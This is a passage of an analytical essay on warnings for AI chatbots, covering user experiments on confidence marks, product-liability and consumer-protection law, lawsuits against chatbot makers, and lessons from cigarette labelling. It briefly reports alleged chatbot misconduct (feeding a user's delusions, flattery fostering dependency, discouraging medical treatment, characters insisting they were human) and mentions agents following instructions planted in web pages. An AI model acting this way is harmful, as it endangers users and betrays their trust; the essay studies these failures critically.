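In Li and Aral's experiment, some people saw answers with the uncertain passages highlighted in orange, and others also saw the confident passages highlighted in green. Highlighting made people less willing to trust an answer or share it with a friend, whether the model's confidence was high or low. So a company that marked its answers honestly could lose trust even in the good ones. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw uncertain words highlighted in red rejected more of the wrong advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to reject more of the right advice. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, too.

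Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answers to difficult medical questions: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. The 192 participants saw one of these or no marks at all, and could also search the web. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often, while scores on each step led them to check less on their own. None of the marks reliably made participants' answers more accurate.

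People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, one assumed that the chatbot had already verified a very confident answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Others thought that a figure such as 85% was the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Some switched between these meanings during the interview. A confidence score can therefore fail at the second step, understanding, even when it is accurate.

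Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. People who saw a high-confidence mark rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence mark. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust rose when it was right and fell sharply when it was wrong, and the type of mark no longer made a detectable difference.

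People lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence mark than when it had carried a low-confidence one. A company that can't estimate its model's confidence well may therefore be better off with no marks, or with cautious ones. This is a legitimate reason to withhold confidence marks, but it applies only to users who find out that an answer was wrong, and many never do.

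These results are limited because participants only saw screenshots. They had no decision to make and nothing to lose by being wrong, so they had little reason to study the mark. Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of the answer but didn't test whether the marks would lead anyone to check it.

### Who checks

Some users check almost every chatbot answer and others check none. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could use any other website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they opened. Many still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mostly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and much less on the answer itself.

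A warning that relies on users to check a chatbot's answers can fail with the people who most need to check. They already trust chatbots and may be the least inclined to believe that the warning applies to them. People who always check gain nothing from a general warning, but a targeted one could save them time by showing them which checks they can skip.

Self-reports make users seem more careful than they are. Almost 95% of the people in the survey by Warren and colleagues said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but that could mean checking one answer in a hundred. In Kim's study, 61% of participants never opened a link, even though the links were directly below the answer.

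A company's other choices can also work against its warnings. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a friendly chatbot and others a neutral one. Those with the friendly chatbot were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Companies make their chatbots friendly because users like it, but that friendliness may weaken the doubt that a warning is meant to create.

### What the companies know

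Almost all of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who spent a few minutes with a chatbot that researchers had set up. None of the experiments followed people for weeks, as some trials of cigarette labels have. None tested whether a warning about hidden instructions improves how people supervise an agent with access to their email, or how people respond to a warning that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken late in a long conversation. These are two of the most specific warnings that AI companies have published, and their effect on users is unknown.

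AI companies are much better placed than university researchers to find out whether warnings change what users do. A company could show a targeted label to a random half of its users and the standard notice to the rest, then compare how often each group opened sources, corrected the chatbot, stopped an agent or cancelled a subscription. With millions of users, it could measure far smaller effects than any university can, and it would see what people did, not just what they said they would do. Blanchard and colleagues found that such field studies are rare. The screenshot experiment had authors at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

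Companies may have privately tested whether warnings change what users do, since they test much smaller changes to their products. A company that found a label clearly increased both safety and loyalty would have good reason to announce it, so their silence is mild evidence that none has. It is only mild because companies also keep favourable results from competitors, and because a company that published evidence that its own notice didn't work would give customers an argument to use against it in court.

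## Whether courts and regulators reward a warning or punish it

Before a company releases a targeted warning, its lawyers will probably consider two kinds of lawsuit. A user who was hurt despite seeing the warning could cite it as proof that the company knew of the danger, while a user who was hurt by a fault the company never mentioned could sue over the failure to warn. Under American law, the user who got no warning usually has the better case. Lawyers have some reason to fear that an honest warning will be used against the company, but they often overestimate the risk.

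### What a plaintiff has to prove

Many of the private lawsuits against chatbot makers are in California. Under the state's standard jury instructions, someone who brings a failure-to-warn claim in strict liability must prove roughly that:

- the company made or sold a product with risks that it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time;
- those risks were a substantial danger when people used or misused the product in a foreseeable way;
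- ordinary consumers wouldn't have recognised the risks;
- the company didn't warn of them adequately; and
- the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

In California, strict liability for failing to warn covers only dangers that were known or could have been discovered. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this limit in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, because it didn't want to turn manufacturers into insurers against unknowable dangers. A plaintiff can also sue for negligence, but must then show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

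A company rarely has to warn about a danger that ordinary consumers already know, and most chatbot users in the survey by Warren and colleagues said they had recently received a false answer. A user who complains that nobody told him chatbots make mistakes therefore has a weak claim. He has a much stronger one if he didn't know that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken after several hours, or that a web page can contain instructions that his agent may follow. So the law gives companies most reason to warn about faults that users wouldn't guess, and the line under the chat box doesn't mention them.

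Causation is harder to predict. If people mostly ignore warnings, a company can argue that a warning wouldn't have saved the plaintiff, and it could call the researchers who ran the experiments on users as witnesses. Some states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but California courts have declined to. The argument is risky, because the plaintiff can reply that if warnings don't work, the company should have changed the design, as the mechanic injured by the exploding tire successfully argued in Texas.

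### How a warning helps and how it hurts

A clear warning can also help a company against other claims. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. A customer who has read a specific warning expects less safety. Warnings make punitive damages less likely too. American plaintiffs have won such damages in cases where the maker knew of a danger and failed to warn, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

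However, a warning can also be used against a company as evidence of what it knew. For a large AI company, that evidence helps a plaintiff less than it seems, because so much of it is already public. A plaintiff trying to prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness in long conversations can quote its August 2025 post, and one suing Anthropic over a jailbreak can quote the prospectus. A company that has told researchers and investors about a fault but hasn't told users is perhaps in the worst position, because its own documents prove that it knew and it has no warning to cite in its defence.

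Companies also worry that adding a warning after an accident will look like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly protects them. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or "a need for a warning or instruction". Without this rule, companies might put off making a product safer until the lawsuit was over. The plaintiff can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

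California's courts are less protective. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply California's version of the rule to strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid more lawsuits. Ten years later, in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing*, it extended that holding to warnings added after an accident.

One killing has led to lawsuits under both the California and federal rules. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and the administrator of his estate sued in federal court. If OpenAI had added a warning about delusions to ChatGPT that September, Adams's estate could probably have shown it to the jury on the strict-liability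 claim, while Soelberg's estate mostly couldn't have.

Both rules cover only steps a company takes after the injury in question. OpenAI published its post about long conversations four months after Adam Raine died, but about two months before the death of Austin Gordon, whose mother brought *Gray v. OpenAI*. In her case, the post is evidence of what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI can argue that it told the public, but this defense would be stronger if the warning had appeared inside ChatGPT, because she can reply that a man in distress wouldn't have been reading the company's blog.

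To see how a lawyer might weigh all this, suppose an agent brings in $240 million a year, and each year ten users suffer serious harm and sue for $1 million each.

| Notice | Share of plaintiffs who win | Cost of the lawsuits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $5 million | – |
| General warning | 40% | $4 million | $1 million |
| Targeted warning | 20% | $2 million | $3 million |

The targeted warning pays for itself unless it drives away customers who bring in more than 1.25% of the agent's revenue. If the general warning drives away nobody, however, the company will prefer it once the targeted one loses more than about 0.8% of that revenue. The number of injuries is the same in every row, because a warning can help the company in court without protecting anyone.

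### Walters and Moffatt

The clearest American example of a court rewarding a company for its chatbot's warnings is a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

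The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as fact. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), ChatGPT had told him during the conversation that it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Riehl had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. The court relied on all of this together, so it didn't decide whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would have been enough alone. The messages in the conversation were much more specific than that disclaimer, because they explained why this summary couldn't be trusted.

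Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would hallucinate. Cautious lawyers fear this argument because every warning about hallucination helps to prove that the company knew. The court rejected the argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any false answer, no matter how much care it took. The court also counted OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors as evidence that the company had not acted with malice.

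The ruling's reach is doubtful. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much, because Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert. He adds that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits have no future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the assumption behind the ruling to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more and take its answers as fact despite the notice under them. The ruling's logic also suits defamation better than other injuries. Walters lost partly because of warnings shown to someone else, which makes sense when the harm depends on what that person believed.

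A Canadian passenger did better in a dispute over a chatbot's advice, though much less was at stake. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

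Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one page of its site against another. AI companies ask their users to do very similar checking in the line under the chat box. But the decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong, and Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer there would have worked.

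Riehl had several reasons to doubt what he read, while Moffatt had none. That explains the different results better than the differences between the two countries' laws do. A business that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions invites them to rely on the answers, so a general notice may protect the business less than it protected OpenAI. Such businesses therefore have good reason to ask their AI suppliers where their products make errors.

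### Lawsuits by users and their families

The lawsuits that could settle what a chatbot maker must tell its users are still at an early stage. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The petitioning plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to warn consumers of ChatGPT's risks, and that features such as its memory, humanlike manner and flattery foster a harmful dependency. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

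In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited its terms of use, under which minors need a parent's consent and users agree not to treat answers as their only source of truth. The advice to seek help was good, but it didn't warn Adam or his parents that ChatGPT's safeguards might weaken as the conversation went on. His parents can also argue that a system able to detect the danger 100 times should have ended the conversation.

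In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, touched on how specific a warning must be when he refused to pause the case over Soelberg's death while the state case went ahead. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he observed that failure to warn depends on the defendants' "actual or constructive" knowledge of the risk, and that the risk to Soelberg may not have been the same as the risk to his mother, Adams. He was deciding only whether the two cases could run side by side, but his reasoning suggests that a warning about self-harm might not cover violence against others. Such a warning would have done little for Adams anyway, because the conversations took place on her son's account.

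A lawsuit over medical advice may test the legal risk of dropping disclaimers from chatbots' answers. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals. If ChatGPT didn't tell Winters so during the conversation, OpenAI will have to argue that a notice somewhere else was enough.

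In the case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it "had no duty to warn", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The dispute is about whether a company must alert others to a dangerous user, so its outcome won't determine what companies must tell users about a faulty product.

The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including failure to warn. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was protected speech.

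Character.AI did have a warning on its chat screen that everything characters say is made up. Garcia's complaint alleged that characters nevertheless insisted they were real people, so a child would have had to believe a small line of text over the character he was talking to. A jury could have decided whether the warning was adequate, but Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

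No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot maker's warning was adequate. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, lists no ruling in that case after April. For now, lawyers advising AI companies have to reason from cases about other products, such as asbestos and tires.

### What the states object to

State attorneys general have taken a different approach from the families. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits with shared counsel and long identical passages. Texas sued later that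 month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Consumer-protection laws generally let a state sue over statements that are likely to mislead people. Unlike a family, the state doesn't have to show that a missing warning injured a particular person.

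Small print is a poor defence to a charge of deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission explains in its guidance for online advertisers, *.com Disclosures* (2013), that a disclosure doesn't stop an advertisement from being deceptive if it contradicts the main claim. A company that advertises a reliable assistant and calls it unreliable in its terms still misleads everyone who doesn't read the terms. The terms are also evidence that the company knew the assistant was unreliable. A regulator or plaintiff could use Microsoft's advertising for Copilot and its "entertainment purposes only" clause against it in this way.

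The Commission has already applied this approach to a smaller company. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without warning customers about the limits of its legal features. In a settlement announced in 2024, it agreed to pay $193,000 and to give that warning to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

Bernard and Hendrix note that the states, in arguing that agents can act against their users' intentions, cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The admissions hurt OpenAI mainly because the states can contrast them with its claims of safety, though a lawyer could reasonably say that disclosure was turned against the company that made it. OpenAI could reduce the contrast by warning more or by boasting less, and boasting less is easier. The suits may therefore lead to more modest advertising but no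 useful warnings.

### Accuracy figures in Texas

Companies that advertise an accuracy figure give regulators a more definite claim to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate.

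Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine under the settlement, which the state announced in September 2024. The company agreed that for five years it would define any such measure it advertised and explain the calculation. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

The settlement favours companies that publish the test along with the error rate, as Anthropic did with its prompt-injection rates. It also gives a nervous company a reason to publish no error rate at all, since a company can't be sued over a misleading error rate it never published. A hospital would then know even less about which product to buy.

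### Italy's new banners

Italy's competition authority has gone furthest in changing the disclaimer under the chat box. It investigated how three companies informed users about hallucinations: the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on April 30 that it had closed all three cases without finding an infringement, because the companies had made binding commitments. It can fine a company that breaks them.

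DeepSeek had told users that they were dealing with an AI and that its answers were "for reference only". GALA, an international alliance of advertising lawyers, reports that the authority considered this insufficient. The notice was generic, and DeepSeek hadn't translated it into Italian. The wording is also odd for a warning, since people consult reference books because they trust them. A user could read the notice without learning that an answer might be false or should be checked.

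DeepSeek replaced it with a permanent banner in Italian, telling users that an AI produced the content and that they should always check the answers because these "may contain inaccuracies". The banner links to the terms of use, which DeepSeek agreed to translate, and another appears at registration. Mistral and NOVA AI also promised permanent notices below the chat window and clearer information before users sign up or pay.

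Apart from its language, the new banner is little better than the notices that ChatGPT and Claude already had, and notices of that sort had small or uncertain effects in the experiments. DeepSeek made a more useful promise to show an extra banner inside the conversation when someone asks about legal, medical or financial matters. This warning is targeted, but at questions where a mistake would be serious rather than those DeepSeek most often gets wrong. The company also promised to reduce hallucinations through better training and access to outside sources, and the authority looked favourably on the combination. A company can therefore expect a better hearing from an Italian regulator if it offers to reduce errors as well as warn about them.

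### What the statutes require

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, a warning will protect a company less than it does in America. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the maker presented it, including its labels and instructions. But according to the preamble, warnings can't by themselves make a defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. It can't exclude this liability by contract either. Neither "Use Copilot at your own risk" nor the clause that puts OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" features outside its standard warranties would be a defence against an injured European consumer's claim.

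The directive has two limits that matter for chatbots. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt. It also doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an inaccurate health column didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is more like the column or faulty software.

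Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has regulated "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must state that such chatbots may not suit some minors. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

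The three-hour reminder is well timed, since OpenAI admits that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. But the required text tells teenagers that they are talking to a machine, which they probably already know, and not that its safeguards may have weakened during the conversation. New York has required similar reminders about companion chatbots since November 2025.

Some New York legislators want to go further. Senate Bill 934, introduced in 2025, would require every generative AI system to display a conspicuous warning that its output may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Most large chatbots could comply with the disclaimer they already display. Another bill would make companies liable for certain harm caused by a chatbot's false or misleading information, even if the companies had told users they were talking to a chatbot. This bill would give companies much more reason to reduce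 errors or to say exactly where they occur, though a company could also respond by refusing to answer risky questions.

### Free speech and compelled warnings

The First Amendment limits which warnings American legislators can require companies to give. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts have since applied this test to various product warnings, and they judge other compelled statements more strictly.

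Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California limit the warnings that governments can require. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the court blocked a rule requiring health warnings to fill a fifth of any advertisement for sugary drinks, because the city hadn't shown that they needed to be so large. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it rejected a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because it considered the warning controversial. One international agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic, but American regulators disagreed.

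By these standards, a state can most safely require general warnings, which are the ones users need least. It could almost certainly require "This chatbot can give false answers", since the companies already admit it. It could probably require ChatGPT to warn that safeguards may weaken in long conversations, because OpenAI has said this in a post, but a competitor could dispute that the warning applied to its own product. A warning that chatbots cause delusions would be much easier to challenge while scientists still disagree about whether they do. A requirement to disclose an error rate would also be much easier to challenge, because the rate depends so much on the test.

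Once a company admits a flaw in its product, a state can more easily require competitors to give the same warning, or require the company to give it more prominently. This is another reason for a cautious lawyer to keep a post vague, but a weak one if the company would benefit from every rival having to give the warning too.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it punishes or fails to reward |
|---|---|---|
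| American failure-to-warn law | A specific warning, inside the product, about a danger that users wouldn't guess | Knowing about a danger and telling only specialists or investors |
| Federal evidence rule | Adding a warning promptly after an injury | Publishing a fault and leaving users unwarned when the next injury happens |
| California evidence rule in strict liability | Warning before anyone gets hurt | Waiting for an injury, since the jury may see the later warning |
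| Defamation law, as in *Walters* | Repeated warnings to a reader who has reason to doubt the answer | Possibly a general notice that trusting readers ignore |
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Accurate answers, and perhaps a clear notice beside them | Correct information that the customer must find elsewhere |
| State consumer-protection laws | Modest advertising, with evidence behind any figure | Confident claims that the small print contradicts |
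| Italian commitments | Permanent notices in the user's language, together with technical repairs | Vague or untranslated notices |
| EU product liability directive | A safer product | Relying on warnings or contract terms to excuse a defect |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Reminders that the chatbot is an AI, and a published suicide procedure | No credit for explaining how safeguards fail |
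| New York's proposed accuracy notice | The general warning that most chatbots already show | No credit for naming the risky kinds of answer |

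## Warnings on cigarettes and medicines

New York's proposed notice would put much the same sentence on every chatbot. Cigarettes in the United States have carried standard warnings like this since 1966, in wording that Congress chose. Each medicine instead has its own warnings, which the maker drafts, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, and the maker must keep up to date.

### When cigarette brands advertised fear

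Long before any law required warnings, cigarette companies reminded smokers that cigarettes could hurt them, because this helped sell one brand against another. Chesterfield's slogan was "Not a cough in a carload". In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), the economist John Calfee argues that competition produced a good deal of health information and that regulators then suppressed it.

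His best evidence comes from the early 1950s. Two studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers caused cancer in mice with cigarette tar. Lorillard, one of the smallest of the six main companies, had introduced Kent in 1952 with a filter that removed much more tar than other brands' filters. Kent's advertisements offered "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Philip Morris said that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". Sales per person had risen almost every year since 1931, but fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954. Business Week asked why an industry would keep up advertising that hurt its own trade.

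According to Calfee's longer working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the four smaller companies all used fear in their advertisements, while the two largest, which had 59% of the market between them, never did. Suppose such advertising shrinks the whole market by 6%. A company with 6% of the market breaks even if its share rises to about 6.4%, but a company with 30% needs almost 32%. Brown & Williamson, which had 6% and relied most on filters, was the only one of the six whose sales grew in 1954. This is evidence for the earlier point that a small company can profit from talking about a danger that every company's product shares.

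Newspapers also reported the cancer studies, so the advertisements weren't the only cause of the fall in sales. Calfee replies that stronger medical news had less effect later, when brands no longer used fear in their advertisements. After the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, sales per person fell by 3.5% and recovered the next year. Scheraga and Calfee's *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found a similar pattern in share prices. The fear advertising reduced the companies' value, while the 1964 report and the labelling laws that followed had no significant effect on it.

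The advertisements informed smokers about cigarettes in general but misled them about the advertised brand. Kent's first filter contained asbestos. When testers measured Kent again in 1955, it yielded six times as much tar as in 1952, because Lorillard had weakened the filter to improve the flavour. A smoker who had switched to Kent for his health was relying on a test of the earlier, stronger filter. Published attack rates for AI agents can also go out of date when a company changes its product.

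### Who ended it

Calfee blames the FTC. In September 1954 it told the cigarette companies that it would no longer accept advertisements that mentioned the throat, the lungs or other parts of the body, or that made claims about tar without scientific proof. Advertisements about taste and pleasure remained acceptable. By the time the FTC formally issued these restrictions as guides a year later, nearly all cigarette advertising complied.

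In *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, Solow (2001) used industry documents and the advertisements to argue that the companies ended the campaign themselves by colluding. In December 1953 the heads of the largest companies met to discuss the cancer scare. According to court records described by The Washington Times (2009), they agreed not to advertise any brand as safer than the others.

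The dates support Solow's account, since the trade press noticed fear advertising declining in the summer of 1954, before the FTC approached the companies. The agreement didn't stop the advertisements immediately or permanently. In 1957, after new tests showed that most filters did little, the smaller companies began advertising low tar again, in what the trade called the "Tar Derby". Average tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40% in about two years. The FTC then negotiated an industry-wide ban on tar claims, which it announced in early 1960, and tar and nicotine levels almost stopped falling. The companies probably began dropping fear advertising themselves in 1954, and the FTC made it harder for any of them to resume it.

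Later evidence casts doubt on Calfee's view that the Tar Derby was a breakthrough for public health. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more, and that the change in design had brought no convincing benefit to public health. Competition had lowered the tar levels that machines measured. AI companies that compete on a published failure rate could likewise improve their test scores much more than they improve users' safety.

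### The "Frank Statement"

The executives also formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) at their December meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, all but one major company took part, with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month, TIRC ran *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at some 43 million people.

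In their statement, the companies called people's health their most important responsibility and promised to pay for research under an independent scientist. But they also said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health". The year before, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed 78 papers and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm the link. The companies kept up their public denials for more than 40 years.

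AI companies have behaved better on this point, since they publicly admit that their products make things up and that safeguards fail. The "Frank Statement" is still a useful warning about promises of research. The cigarette companies offered research as a reason to wait before drawing conclusions, and smokers had no way to learn what the companies' own scientists already thought.

### The label of 1965

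In 1964 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required every cigarette pack and advertisement to state that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott credits this rule with provoking the first wave of federal laws on tobacco marketing. In 1965 Congress replaced the rule's warning with a milder one, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Congress required it only on packs, and for several years the FTC couldn't require a warning in advertisements.

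The law also barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on the pack. In 1969 Congress strengthened the warning and also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of correctly labelled cigarettes.

The Supreme Court decided what this meant for injured smokers in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. A jury found that Liggett should have warned her before 1966, but it put 80% of the responsibility on her, which ruled out damages on that claim under New Jersey law. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising. The Court held that the 1965 law didn't block lawsuits for damages but that the 1969 law blocked some of them. Smokers could no longer argue that a company's advertising after 1969 should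 have carried a fuller warning, but they could still sue over fraud, a broken promise or a conspiracy to hide the facts.

The label therefore gave the companies something valuable in exchange for a sentence that barely reduced sales. Once they had printed it, they had little legal reason to tell smokers more. A federal law that prescribed a line such as "AI can make mistakes" and blocked any further requirement would do the same for chatbot makers, who already print that line. Most of them would have strong reason to support it. If the law instead made the line a minimum, a user who got hurt could still argue that the company should have warned him about a danger he wouldn't have guessed.

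### What pictures achieved

Warnings on packs may still work, even though the early labels were weak. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) describes a much more realistic experiment than any yet published on chatbot warnings. The researchers recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks. For half of them, staff covered the top half of the front and back of each pack with a warning and a picture of a harm that smoking causes. The others got one of the existing text warnings on the side of their packs.

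| Result after four weeks | Text warning | Picture warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Hadn't smoked for the past week | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about the health risks in the past week | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Fear caused by the warning, from 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

For every 53 smokers who got picture warnings, about one more had given up smoking for a week than without them. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to one extra quitter in every 27 smokers. Smokers reported their own behaviour, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

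The last row of the table matters most for chatbots. The pictures made smokers feel the danger, think about it and talk about it, but didn't persuade them that smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. So a warning can change behaviour without giving people new information if it is large, vivid and hard to avoid, but the line under the chat box has none of these qualities.

Other experiments are less encouraging about behaviour. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2016) pooled earlier experiments and found that pictures beat text on 20 of 25 outcomes, but these were mostly reactions and intentions. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) followed daily smokers who weren't ready to quit for three months. Graphic packs made them like their cigarettes less and think more about quitting,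 but didn't make them smoke less or quit more often. The trial had only about 350 participants, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Brewer and colleagues found. It is also possible that pictures mainly help people who already want to stop.

By 2014, 77 countries and territories required picture warnings on cigarette packs. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Review of multiple studies finds graphic cigarette pack warnings linked to reductions* (2016) describes a review of nearly three dozen international studies. Two of the researchers from the four-week trial were on the review team. Overall, smokers tried to quit more often and smoked less after a country strengthened its warnings. But governments often raise tobacco taxes or ban smoking in public places at around the same time. Brewer and colleagues also acknowledge that some studies found no change.

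Warnings also lose some of their effect as people get used to them. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, includes a study of smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in which both text and picture warnings lost some of their effect over time. Canada's warnings lost less than Britain's. Governments have to replace warnings from time to time to keep them effective.

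### Why American packs still have no pictures

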